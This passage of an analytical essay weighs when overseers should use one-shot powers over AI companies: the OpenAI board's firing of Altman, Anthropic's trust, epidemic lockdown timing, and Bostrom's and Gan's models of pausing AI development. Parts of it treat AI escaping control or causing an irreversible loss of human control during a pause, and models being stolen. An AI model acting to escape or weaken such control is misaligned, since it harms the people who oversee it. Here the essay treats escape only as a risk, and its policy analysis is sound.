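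Others argue that the board acted too early, because it had not checked its evidence. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman's previous employer, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. It did not occur to him to ask Lightcap about it, or to speak to several other colleagues whose experiences he described. He still held the same view of Altman in 2025, but said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

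The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board that commissioned the review owed its position to Altman's return, so the review was not entirely detached. McCauley had doubts about the impartiality of Bret Taylor, one of the committee's two members, although Sutskever said he had no reason to question it. OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its conclusions.

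Most of the missing checks were conversations with a handful of colleagues, which would have taken days or weeks. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever repeated their main charges under oath more than a year later, so the checks probably would not have changed the directors' minds, and information that cannot change a decision has no option value. A proper inquiry would have done little to the directors' estimate of the danger, p, but it could have convinced other people, which might have raised s, the chance that the dismissal would last.

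The evidence points more to poor preparation than to bad timing. When the directors announced their decision, they had no detailed explanation ready for staff and no understanding with Microsoft. Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, had not committed to defending the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati had told them she would not serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. The directors had gained a majority during the long wait but had not used the time to prepare for what would follow the vote.

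The argument for secrecy was that Altman might have stopped the board if it had consulted more widely. This risk was serious because the majority was narrow and he had already tried to remove one of its members. But the directors could have prepared more without telling anyone else. They could have written a fuller statement and asked Murati for a firm commitment, since she already knew that Altman's removal was under discussion. Sutskever had talked to her about it "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

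We can't know whether better preparation would have been enough. Many employees stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed, and a longer statement would not have changed that. Others signed the letter for reasons that had little to do with Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Persuading Microsoft beforehand not to hire the staff would have removed her reason for signing, but the directors would have had to tell Altman's most powerful ally about the plan.

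### How boards usually time dismissals

Company boards seem to dismiss chief executives too rarely. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) estimates a model in which a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost. Large American companies fire only about 2 percent of their chief executives each year. To explain this low rate, Taylor has to assume that the average board behaves as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to the entrenchment of chief executives rather than to a real cost to shareholders, and estimates that eliminating entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3 percent.

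Such boards overestimate C in the break-even probability C/L, or include costs to themselves in it, and so demand too much evidence. OpenAI's directors instead underestimated C, because they did not foresee how much damage the dismissal would do. Taylor's result therefore gives reason to suspect that boards wait too long on average, but it does not show that OpenAI's board should have acted sooner. His model also measures a company's value to its shareholders, while OpenAI's directors had a duty to a nonprofit mission.

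Boards also tend to act when business is bad. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive. They found that a fall in an industry's performance from very good to very poor roughly doubled the chance of a forced departure, although no chief executive controls the whole industry. One possible explanation is that poor results make a dismissal easier to defend. A board that worries about safety can't count on poor results, because a company may take large risks and be very profitable for years. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman when the company was growing fast, for reasons that its commercial results did not show.

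The law does not require poor results before a nonprofit's board can dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the nonprofit's mission. He also said a board should not tolerate the release of a model without a required safety review, even if the model later proved safe. The questions he answered assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, so his testimony concerns a board's duties, not what Altman did.

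### Who can stop an AI company now

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can delay the launch of new models, which is a narrower power than dismissal. It gained this authority in September 2024, when Altman left the committee (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board" (Peters). By November 2025 the committee had four members, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Fortune (2025) reported that agreements with regulators in California and Delaware had made his position more important.

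The committee oversees safety practices across the company. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the US government under two administrations. Christiano was one of the safety experts OpenAI considered for its board before Altman's dismissal, when the directors could not agree on new members. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board.

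A committee that delays a release does not need employees to accept a new leader, so a delay may be easier to sustain than a dismissal. But the committee relies on the company's executives to brief it on safety tests, and the old board's main complaint was that management gave it unreliable information. If the committee learns of a problem only after a release, it can no longer delay that release.

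The power to dismiss Altman also still exists, but Musk's lawyer pointed out at the trial that Altman was chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees. When asked whether he could fire himself if necessary, Altman eventually replied that he had "no present intent of doing so". The other directors would have to make the decision, and they would again need a majority and a successor.

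Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained legal power by waiting. Kingston quotes the company's announcement of 14 April 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. Before then, they could not have outvoted the other directors. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Ben Bernanke, who wrote the earlier rule on irreversible investment, is now a trustee.

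The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to persuade the directors they appointed to do it, or replace those directors. Replacing them first would give the chief executive time to respond, a risk OpenAI's directors avoided by acting in secret. Selling shares to the public also brings in investors who could object to a dismissal. The trust's majority on the board gives it enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, but nobody yet knows whether the staff would stay afterward.

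## Where to place a single temporary pause

A dismissal or a disclosure changes things permanently, but a temporary pause only provides time, and the danger may still be there when it ends. If an overseer can pause only once, the best weeks or months to do so depend on what the time is for and how the danger develops afterwards.

### A single lockdown

*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) studies an exact version of this problem: when to impose a measure, such as a lockdown, that a society can bear only briefly and only once. It uses a standard model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, or recovered and immune. At the start of an epidemic, each infected person infects R₀ others on average. When only a share S of the population is still susceptible, that number falls to R₀ × S, and infections decline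 once it drops below 1.

In the paper's main example, R₀ is 2.5, so infections peak when 60 percent of people have caught the disease. About 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and these people go on to infect others, so 89 percent have caught the disease by the end of the epidemic. Di Lauro and colleagues call the extra 29 percentage points the overshoot.

If a lockdown comes very early, nearly everyone is still susceptible when it ends, and the few remaining infections grow into an epidemic almost as large as it would have been without the lockdown. A later lockdown leads to a smaller rebound because more people are already immune, but more people also fall ill before it starts.

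An early lockdown does gain time. The lockdown in the example prevents four of every five transmissions and lasts twice as long as a typical infection. The number of infections falls during the lockdown and takes time to grow back, so locking down at the very start delays the epidemic by about 2.7 times the length of an infection. If an infection lasts a week, a two-week lockdown delays the epidemic by about 19 days. Starting early is the best use of the lockdown if a treatment or more hospital beds are on the way.

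The other two goals are easiest to compare for an idealised lockdown that stops all transmission until almost nobody is infected. With R₀ at 2.5, the model gives these results:

| Share who have caught the disease when the lockdown starts | Highest share infected at once before it | Highest share infected at once after it | Total who catch the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 23.3% | – | 89% |
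| 5% | 3.0% | 20.4% | 88% |
| 21% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 83% |
| 60% | 23.3% | No rebound | 60% |
| 75% | 23.3% | No rebound | 75% |

A lockdown that starts before the peak splits one climb into two, whose heights (the second and third columns) add up to the original 23.3 percent. To keep hospitals from overflowing, the overseer should therefore make the two climbs equal by starting when 21 percent of people have caught the disease. To minimise total infections, the overseer should wait for the peak, when immunity is just high enough to prevent a rebound.

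A real lockdown is imperfect and takes time to work, so it should start before the peak. Di Lauro and colleagues found that total infections are lowest if the lockdown starts slightly less than its own length before the peak would otherwise have come. The lockdown is then in force while the most people are infected, so it prevents the most transmissions.

The 2009 influenza pandemic included both early and later school closures. Many schools outside Mexico closed after their first case, which delayed the epidemic but left it nearly as large once they reopened. In Britain, the summer holidays came later in the epidemic, split it into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced total infections.

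### Late information and uneven epidemics

These dates assume that the overseer knows exactly how far the epidemic has spread. If the overseer wants the lowest possible peak but starts the idealised lockdown one infection length too early, the highest peak is 19.7 percent instead of 11.7 percent. If the lockdown starts one infection length too late, the highest peak is 22.0 percent. Either mistake loses most of the benefit, but starting late loses more because infections are climbing faster by then. Di Lauro and colleagues cite related work that also found that starting slightly late does more harm than starting early by the same amount.

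Reports of infections also arrive late. At the start of this epidemic, infections double in about half an infection length, so an overseer who waits for reports to reach the ideal level will act too late. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time using noisy infection data* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) tested an algorithm on simulated COVID-19 and Ebola epidemics with delayed and incomplete reports. At each weekly or fortnightly review, the algorithm projected infections about two weeks ahead and chose between no measures, social distancing and a full lockdown. Unless reports were extremely late, it did better than fixed thresholds or a fixed timetable, and earlier decisions gave better control at lower cost. These measures can be repeated, so the results do not give a best date for a single lockdown. But an overseer with only one lockdown cannot correct a mistake at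 the next review, and so has even more reason to act on a forecast.

A single date may also suit some places and not others. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities in which the disease arrived at different times. A simultaneous lockdown reached some communities before their epidemic had begun and others after it had ended. In one such population, simultaneous lockdowns reduced infections much less than separate ones, which each community started when about 40 percent of its people had caught the disease. The separate lockdowns cut total infections from 75 to 63 percent of the population.

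The case for waiting until the peak of an epidemic is that infections use up the supply of susceptible people, so the danger shrinks by itself and a pause near the peak only has to stop the spread that remains. Nothing similar makes an advanced AI system safer as it spreads. A pause in AI development is more like an early lockdown, which is worth having only if people use the time to find a remedy. But while a vaccine may arrive at about the same time however the epidemic develops, research on making AI safe may depend on having advanced AI to study, which is the main reason some writers want the pause to come late.

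### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He starts by maximising the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Without superintelligence he puts this at 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, launching now is better than never launching when

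(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds if x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety research may make a later launch less dangerous. Waiting a year costs the lives of the people who die of ordinary causes in that year, about one in 40 in this model. In return, the risk of the launch falls. The best moment comes when a further year would lower the risk by no more than the deaths it would cost. For a risk that falls at a steady rate k, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

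P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105 and P* is 18.6 percent. A risk of 20 percent then takes about eight months to fall to P*.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

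| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short at the top of the table because waiting does little to reduce the risk, and at the bottom because research soon removes most of it. A risk that is high and falls slowly justifies the longest delays.

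So far the model gives a launch date but no reason to pause at one stage of development rather than another. Bostrom then supplies one by assuming that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), to study. Before AGI exists, they can study only weaker systems and theories. Afterwards they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows again because the easiest discoveries come first.

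In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. A 1.3-year pause starting when AGI becomes available would cut a 20 percent risk to about 10.5 percent. A pause of the same length before AGI, when the risk falls by 5 percent a year, would cut it only to about 18.7 percent. The same number of people would die of ordinary causes during either pause.

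The best length for the pause depends on the risk when AGI becomes available. In the scenario with the slower middle period, Bostrom finds that it is best not to pause if the risk is 1 percent, to pause for 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, for 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and for 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. These results also assume that people discount future years by 3 percent annually, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that extra years matter somewhat less to people who already expect many.

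These lengths are misleadingly precise. The periods of faster progress end 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years after AGI arrives because Bostrom chose those dates. The model therefore implies that people should stop waiting when research slows down, but it cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

If Bostrom also lets people choose the speed of the stage before AGI, the best plan is often to reach AGI sooner and then pause. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, with the risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 5 percent a year. The best plan then launches 3.7 years earlier than a plan with neither acceleration nor a pause. An early pause would instead add time to the stage where Bostrom expects research to achieve least.

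The best length for the pause depends on the ordinary death rate. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, for instance because of new weapons, the best pause at a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

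Bostrom also considers people who do not know the risk but can test the system. They test it each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a risk of 20 percent fails 20 percent of the time. The best plan is then a stopping rule based on the test results rather than a fixed launch date. In the scenario with the slower middle period, the system would launch after an average of 1.4 years if its risk was 1 percent when AGI arrived, and 8.9 years if its risk was 99 percent. On average, testing lengthens the pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others.

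### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this surprising because Bostrom is a philosopher known for stressing the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the far future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that Bostrom states the restriction openly, but thinks it lets him argue for haste while disowning the conclusion. Bostrom had already written that he was examining one moral perspective and leaving the other for later work, and that his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

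Counting only the lives of people now alive greatly shortens how long people should wait. Suppose instead that an overseer wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year. The overseer should then wait until the yearly proportional improvement in safety no longer exceeds that background risk, a rule that Bostrom credits to Damon Binder. If the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months when only people now alive count. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right from this wider perspective.

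Counting future people does not make an early pause better than a late one. If safety research is most productive once AGI exists, that is the best time for a fixed-length pause, whether the aim is to protect people alive now or all future generations. Häggström's objection therefore matters for how long to pause and whether to hurry towards AGI, but much less for when to use a single pause.

Häggström also objects that the model replaces people's real preferences with a calculation about length and quality of life. He expects, without citing a survey, that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for people who value each additional year less than the last, which lengthens some delays. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, it changes an immediate launch to a wait of 1.1 years. But this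 adjustment cannot represent someone who rejects the gamble outright or cares about generations not yet born. Bostrom discusses concern for others only among people alive today, and he thinks older people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out younger people's wish to save their grandparents.

Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom could answer that people who die during a long delay have not consented to it either. But a delay would leave people facing dangers they already faced, while a launch would expose everyone to a new danger that a few people had chosen to create. If Häggström is right, a pause may need to last long enough for the public to decide, whatever the state of safety research.

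A more direct weakness of a late pause is that someone could steal the system during the pause, or it could escape control while researchers were studying it. Bostrom's main model excludes this risk by assuming that AGI causes no catastrophe until people launch it. In the example where a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk from 20 to 10.5 percent, ordinary deaths offset about a third of the benefit. The rest disappears if the paused system has more than about an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the pause, or roughly 0.5 percent a month. A late pause therefore makes sense only if people can hold a very powerful system safely for more than a year.

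### Standing still and moving forward

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed several ways for the US government to slow its own companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), written after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on the subject, sets out four options:

- A temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers.
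- Minimum shares of computing power for particular purposes, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- A rule that companies may use an AI model to help with AI research only if its training finished at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A cap on the risk each company may create, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

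The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if assessors can apply it competently, partly because it slows companies most when the danger is greatest. Fixed shares of computing power add most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of these proposals that includes the danger Bostrom's main model leaves out. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

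Gan divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from operating the current model, and it adds up for as long as that model exists. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. Slower development leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because companies still take the same steps, but it adds months of state hazard. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Slowing down or pausing therefore improves safety mainly by giving researchers time to learn how to reduce both kinds of hazard in every later model.

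If development resumes at its old pace after the pause, a short pause changes the total hazard by a simple amount. Each month saves

m × A − w

where m measures how much of the later hazard a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start of Gan's scenario m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month saves 0.117. A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so the 1.386 ahead corresponds to 75 percent.

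About 15 months later, AI has covered half the distance to the final level. Three-quarters of the hazard is still ahead, so A is about 1.04. But w has risen to about 0.053, so a month of pausing saves only about 0.036. Safety research would have to be nearly twice as productive then for a month's pause to save as much as it did at the start. After month 15.9, pausing raises the total hazard. At the end of the 18 months, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so keeping the final model running for another month would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

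### Pausing first or pausing later

Gan then compared start dates for a 12-month pause in which companies switch the computing power they were using for improving AI to safety research. The table shows how the best date changes if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if knowledge gained from weak models is less useful for strong ones.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Share of early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk of catastrophe |
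|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

A long wait helps only in the last row, and only slightly, because pausing at once would leave a risk of 30 percent. Tripling the productivity of later research does not justify waiting if early knowledge remains fully useful. Gan's early date is still late by Bostrom's standards, because AI can already automate all coding at month 0. The table therefore does not support pausing years before that.

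A limit on monthly risk can change the best date. Gan combines a ceiling on the hazard of about 5 percent a month, shared among three companies, with a deadline of 12 months' delay for every stage of development, which represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. A pause fails if it starts after the companies have broken the ceiling, however much they learn from it, and may also fail if it starts so early that much of the knowledge fades before it is needed. With the assumptions in the last row, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both limits under a looser ceiling of 15 percent a month, and no start date works under the stricter ceiling.

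Under the original assumptions, a more demanding plan can meet the stricter ceiling. To do so, safety research must cut the final model's state hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months when all computing power goes to safety, so this takes at least 17.2 months. There are 30 months available, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

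The plan that comes closest to this minimum puts the pause first. Companies use all their computing power for safety research for 12 months, then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so they can match the original pace with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent and keep using the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

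Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They receive nothing during the first two years, because the companies serve nobody until the final model is ready in month 30. If the government can rule out any productivity below the level Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers pauses for 7.5 months. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the plan also leaves a risk of 8 percent.

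These figures are not forecasts, since they rest on inputs that Gan describes as judgments rather than estimates. The most important input, the productivity of safety research, comes indirectly from the AI Futures Project, which suggested as an example that a well-run risk cap might lower the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that reduction as the result of a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The model therefore assumes that a year at the start is very valuable. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75.

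The monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a lower total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The total risk is lower in Gan's plan because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

A pause in AI development can have a rebound too, because companies may keep installing chips while they wait and then advance faster than they otherwise would have. In Gan's model, an early 12-month pause still lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points if companies learn nothing from it but resume with the extra computing power, because they spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. Under the same conditions, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The early pause's benefit depends on the assumption that taking a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous in total.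 If rushing makes each step riskier, even the early pause could do harm.

### How long a rival allows

If only one country pauses, its lead over its rivals limits how long the pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If American companies stopped, the group expects China to need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

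Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why catching up takes longer than the lead. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. If copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

When copying contributes about four times as much to a follower's progress as its own research, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. A follower that relied only on its own research at a steady speed would catch up in six months.

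A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, so it can effectively pause only once, even if the law allows a second pause. This is a reason to save the lead for the stage when time is most valuable, as the AI Futures Project recommends. But slowing down late is also dangerous if the rival keeps going.

Gan simulated several rules for the leading country while its rival kept racing. With no rules, the global risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe in either country, was 80 percent. A risk ceiling lowered the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raised the global risk to 97 percent. A rule against using recent models for AI research raised the global risk to 87 percent. Both rules slowed the leader near the end, so the rival caught up when AI was most dangerous. A rule that limited AI research to 5 percent of computing power and reserved 25 percent for safety spread the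 delay over the whole period and lowered the global risk to 41 percent. These results assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them reaches the final level.

The countries could instead pause together. In the same model, a 12-month joint pause lowers the global risk to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. Its advantage is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent if, as before, the danger ends everywhere when one country finishes. If the follower's own development remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 79 percent.

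A joint pause becomes harder to maintain as it goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would advance. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap had not changed. Each country therefore has less time to discover cheating and respond, and has to pay for more inspections. In Gan's example, an agreement remains worthwhile for both sides through month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree.

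Gan chose the values each country places on cooperation and control for illustration, so the exact numbers of months mean little. The finding that the leader has less time to respond when the countries are more similar is more reliable. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, a six-month lead would give the leader only 4.4 months to respond instead of 12. A pause between near equals therefore needs good inspections from the first day.

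### What makes an early pause better

Bostrom and Gan reach different answers mainly because they disagree about when safety research is most productive and how dangerous AGI is during a pause. Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses fastest once AGI exists, and that people can hold AGI without much danger while they do it. In Gan's main scenario, research productivity is constant, and the final model is extremely dangerous even when nobody is trying to improve it. Bostrom's late pause can work if a paused system's monthly hazard is well below 0.5 percent. If the hazard is close to Gan's figure of 0.6 a month, the pause should come before the final system exists.

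The best time to pause also depends on how well early safety research transfers to stronger models. If methods developed for today's models still work on later ones, each month of early research makes all the later steps safer, and an early pause is better unless later research is far more productive. If most of those methods stop working, an early pause mainly delays the danger, much as the early school closures did in 2009.

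The calculations so far assume that the overseer will still be able to pause later. The AI Futures Project warns that a government which plans to wait might change its mind, or might not agree that AI has reached the critical level until companies have already passed it. In the last row of Gan's table, waiting until month 9.2 lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once. Waiting is therefore better only if the overseer is at least 94 percent likely to keep the power to pause until then. With Bostrom's assumptions, a pause after AGI cuts a 20 percent risk by 9.5 points and an earlier one cuts it by 1.3, so waiting is better even if the overseer has only a 14 percent chance of keeping that power.

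The case for an earlier or more evenly spread slowdown is also stronger if a rival is unrestrained, because a leader that slows only at the end gives the rival a chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage. The same is true if a remedy, such as better protection against model theft, will arrive on a fixed date regardless of what AI companies do. The case for a late pause is strongest if the overseer securely controls every advanced system, faces no close rival, and expects to learn far more from the final system than from earlier ones.

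Before anyone has to choose when to pause, researchers could test whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, and outside experts could try to steal or misuse a model that a company is supposed to be holding securely. Gan points out that nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Until someone does, an overseer who delays the pause is guessing that later research will be much more productive and that the power to pause will still be there.

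## Does using a power make it harder to use again?

An overseer who saves a power for a worse danger is assuming that using it now would wear it out. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, S (the chance that a power works later if its holder uses it now) would have to be well below P (the chance that it works later if its holder leaves it alone). In the running example, using the power on the first danger gains 10, and a working power is worth 29 against a later one. If no more evidence about the first danger will arrive, the overseer should act when

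10 + 29S > 29P

If an unused power is certain to work, S has to be above about 66 percent, as before. But an untried power may fail, and if P is only 50 percent, S needs to be above only about 16 percent. Using a power may also make it more reliable, so that S is higher than P. An overseer could then be right to use the power against a danger that would not justify its use by itself. A use that has a net loss of 5 on the present danger is still worthwhile if it raises the chance that the power works later by more than about 17 percentage points.

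### The dispute over "pausing credit"

People who favour a pause in AI development disagree about whether a first pause would make a second one harder. Those who want to wait often seem to assume that politicians and the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, a stock that one of their critics calls "pausing credit". They want to save those months for when AI is more dangerous. They also expect that if a pause comes and no disaster seems close, voters will conclude that the warnings were wrong, especially if the pause has hurt the economy, and may then oppose other safety measures too.

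People who want a pause as soon as possible think a first pause would make a second more likely. They argue that a lasting pause needs ways to track chips, agreements between countries and officials who know how to enforce both. A government that has put these in place once can use them again, and it won't be trying them for the first time when a mistake could be fatal. They also argue that many people dislike AI but see no point in demanding a pause because they think nobody can stop it. If they saw a government stop it once, more of them might demand another pause.

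Supporters of an early pause also doubt that anyone could start a late one on time, because governments would first have to win support, settle the technical details and negotiate, perhaps for years. If they are right, P is low for an unprepared pause, and an overseer who waits is saving an option that may not work.

The best counter-argument comes from Covid-19. Before 2020, few people objected in principle to strong measures against a pandemic. Governments then gained a lot of experience using them, but many people came to resent them, and opponents have had years to organise. Officials may therefore be better prepared for the next pandemic while the public is less willing to cooperate. On this view, practice helps only if people think afterwards that the measure worked, was fair and did more good than harm.

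Supporters of an early pause reply that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a halt in AI research. They add that the pandemic had some lasting benefits, such as experience in producing vaccines quickly, and that any second pause would concern more powerful AI, which people would probably fear more. These are good reasons to expect less resentment than after Covid-19, but they are weaker if a pause lowers investment and share prices, which would affect people who never use AI.

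A badly timed first pause could also make a later one harder, even if the first met little opposition at the start. Suppose a government stops its own companies when the immediate danger is low. Foreign rivals catch up, and the companies can truthfully say that the pause prevented very little. Even some people who accept much of the case for pausing early think an early pause is about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it.

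Another objection is that an agency in charge of an AI pause would make the pause permanent. Critics compare it to nuclear power, where an agency created to prevent accidents is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity, so it has little reason to let the industry grow. These critics accept that a first use would strengthen the power, but they see that as the problem. Enough people may share this fear to block the first pause.

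A country's lead over its rivals is more like a limited stock than public support is, because a country that pauses alone uses up its lead however popular the pause is. If its rivals pause too, the lead matters much less, and the dispute is mostly about whether people would support another pause.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

An overseer who acts when a danger is 20 percent likely will raise a false alarm 80 percent of the time, so S depends mainly on whether the power survives false alarms. Suppose the power survives 95 percent of justified uses and 50 percent of false alarms. S is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 59 percent, which is too low to justify acting in the running example if P is 1. If the power instead survives 60 percent of false alarms, S is 67 percent, and the overseer should act. If a prevented disaster leaves no visible evidence, the public may treat even a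 justified use as a false alarm, which would lower S.

Researchers can measure this effect with tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false alarms. In the early 2010s, about three-quarters of warnings were followed by no tornado in the warned area. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people in places that have had more false alarms.

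In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for this pattern in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared each tornado's casualties with the share of local warnings that had been false, controlling for other differences between tornadoes and places. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

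These effects are large but far smaller than the total loss that a one-shot power would suffer. If warnings normally prevent half of the deaths that tornadoes would otherwise cause, a 12 to 29 percent increase in deaths means that the warnings lose 12 to 29 percent of their effect. That loss reflects a long local history of false alarms, and a single false alarm would presumably cause a much smaller loss.

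Surveys of residents disagree about whether the effect exists. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 participants in total. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a participant's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the participant would take shelter. Participants overestimated how accurate warnings were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

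Earlier survey research had also found that residents did not know how common false alarms were in their county and disagreed about what counted as one. But it found that people in counties with more false alarms responded less to warnings. Both findings can be true if people learn from experience without keeping count, just as someone may stop trusting a smoke detector without knowing how often it has gone off for no reason.

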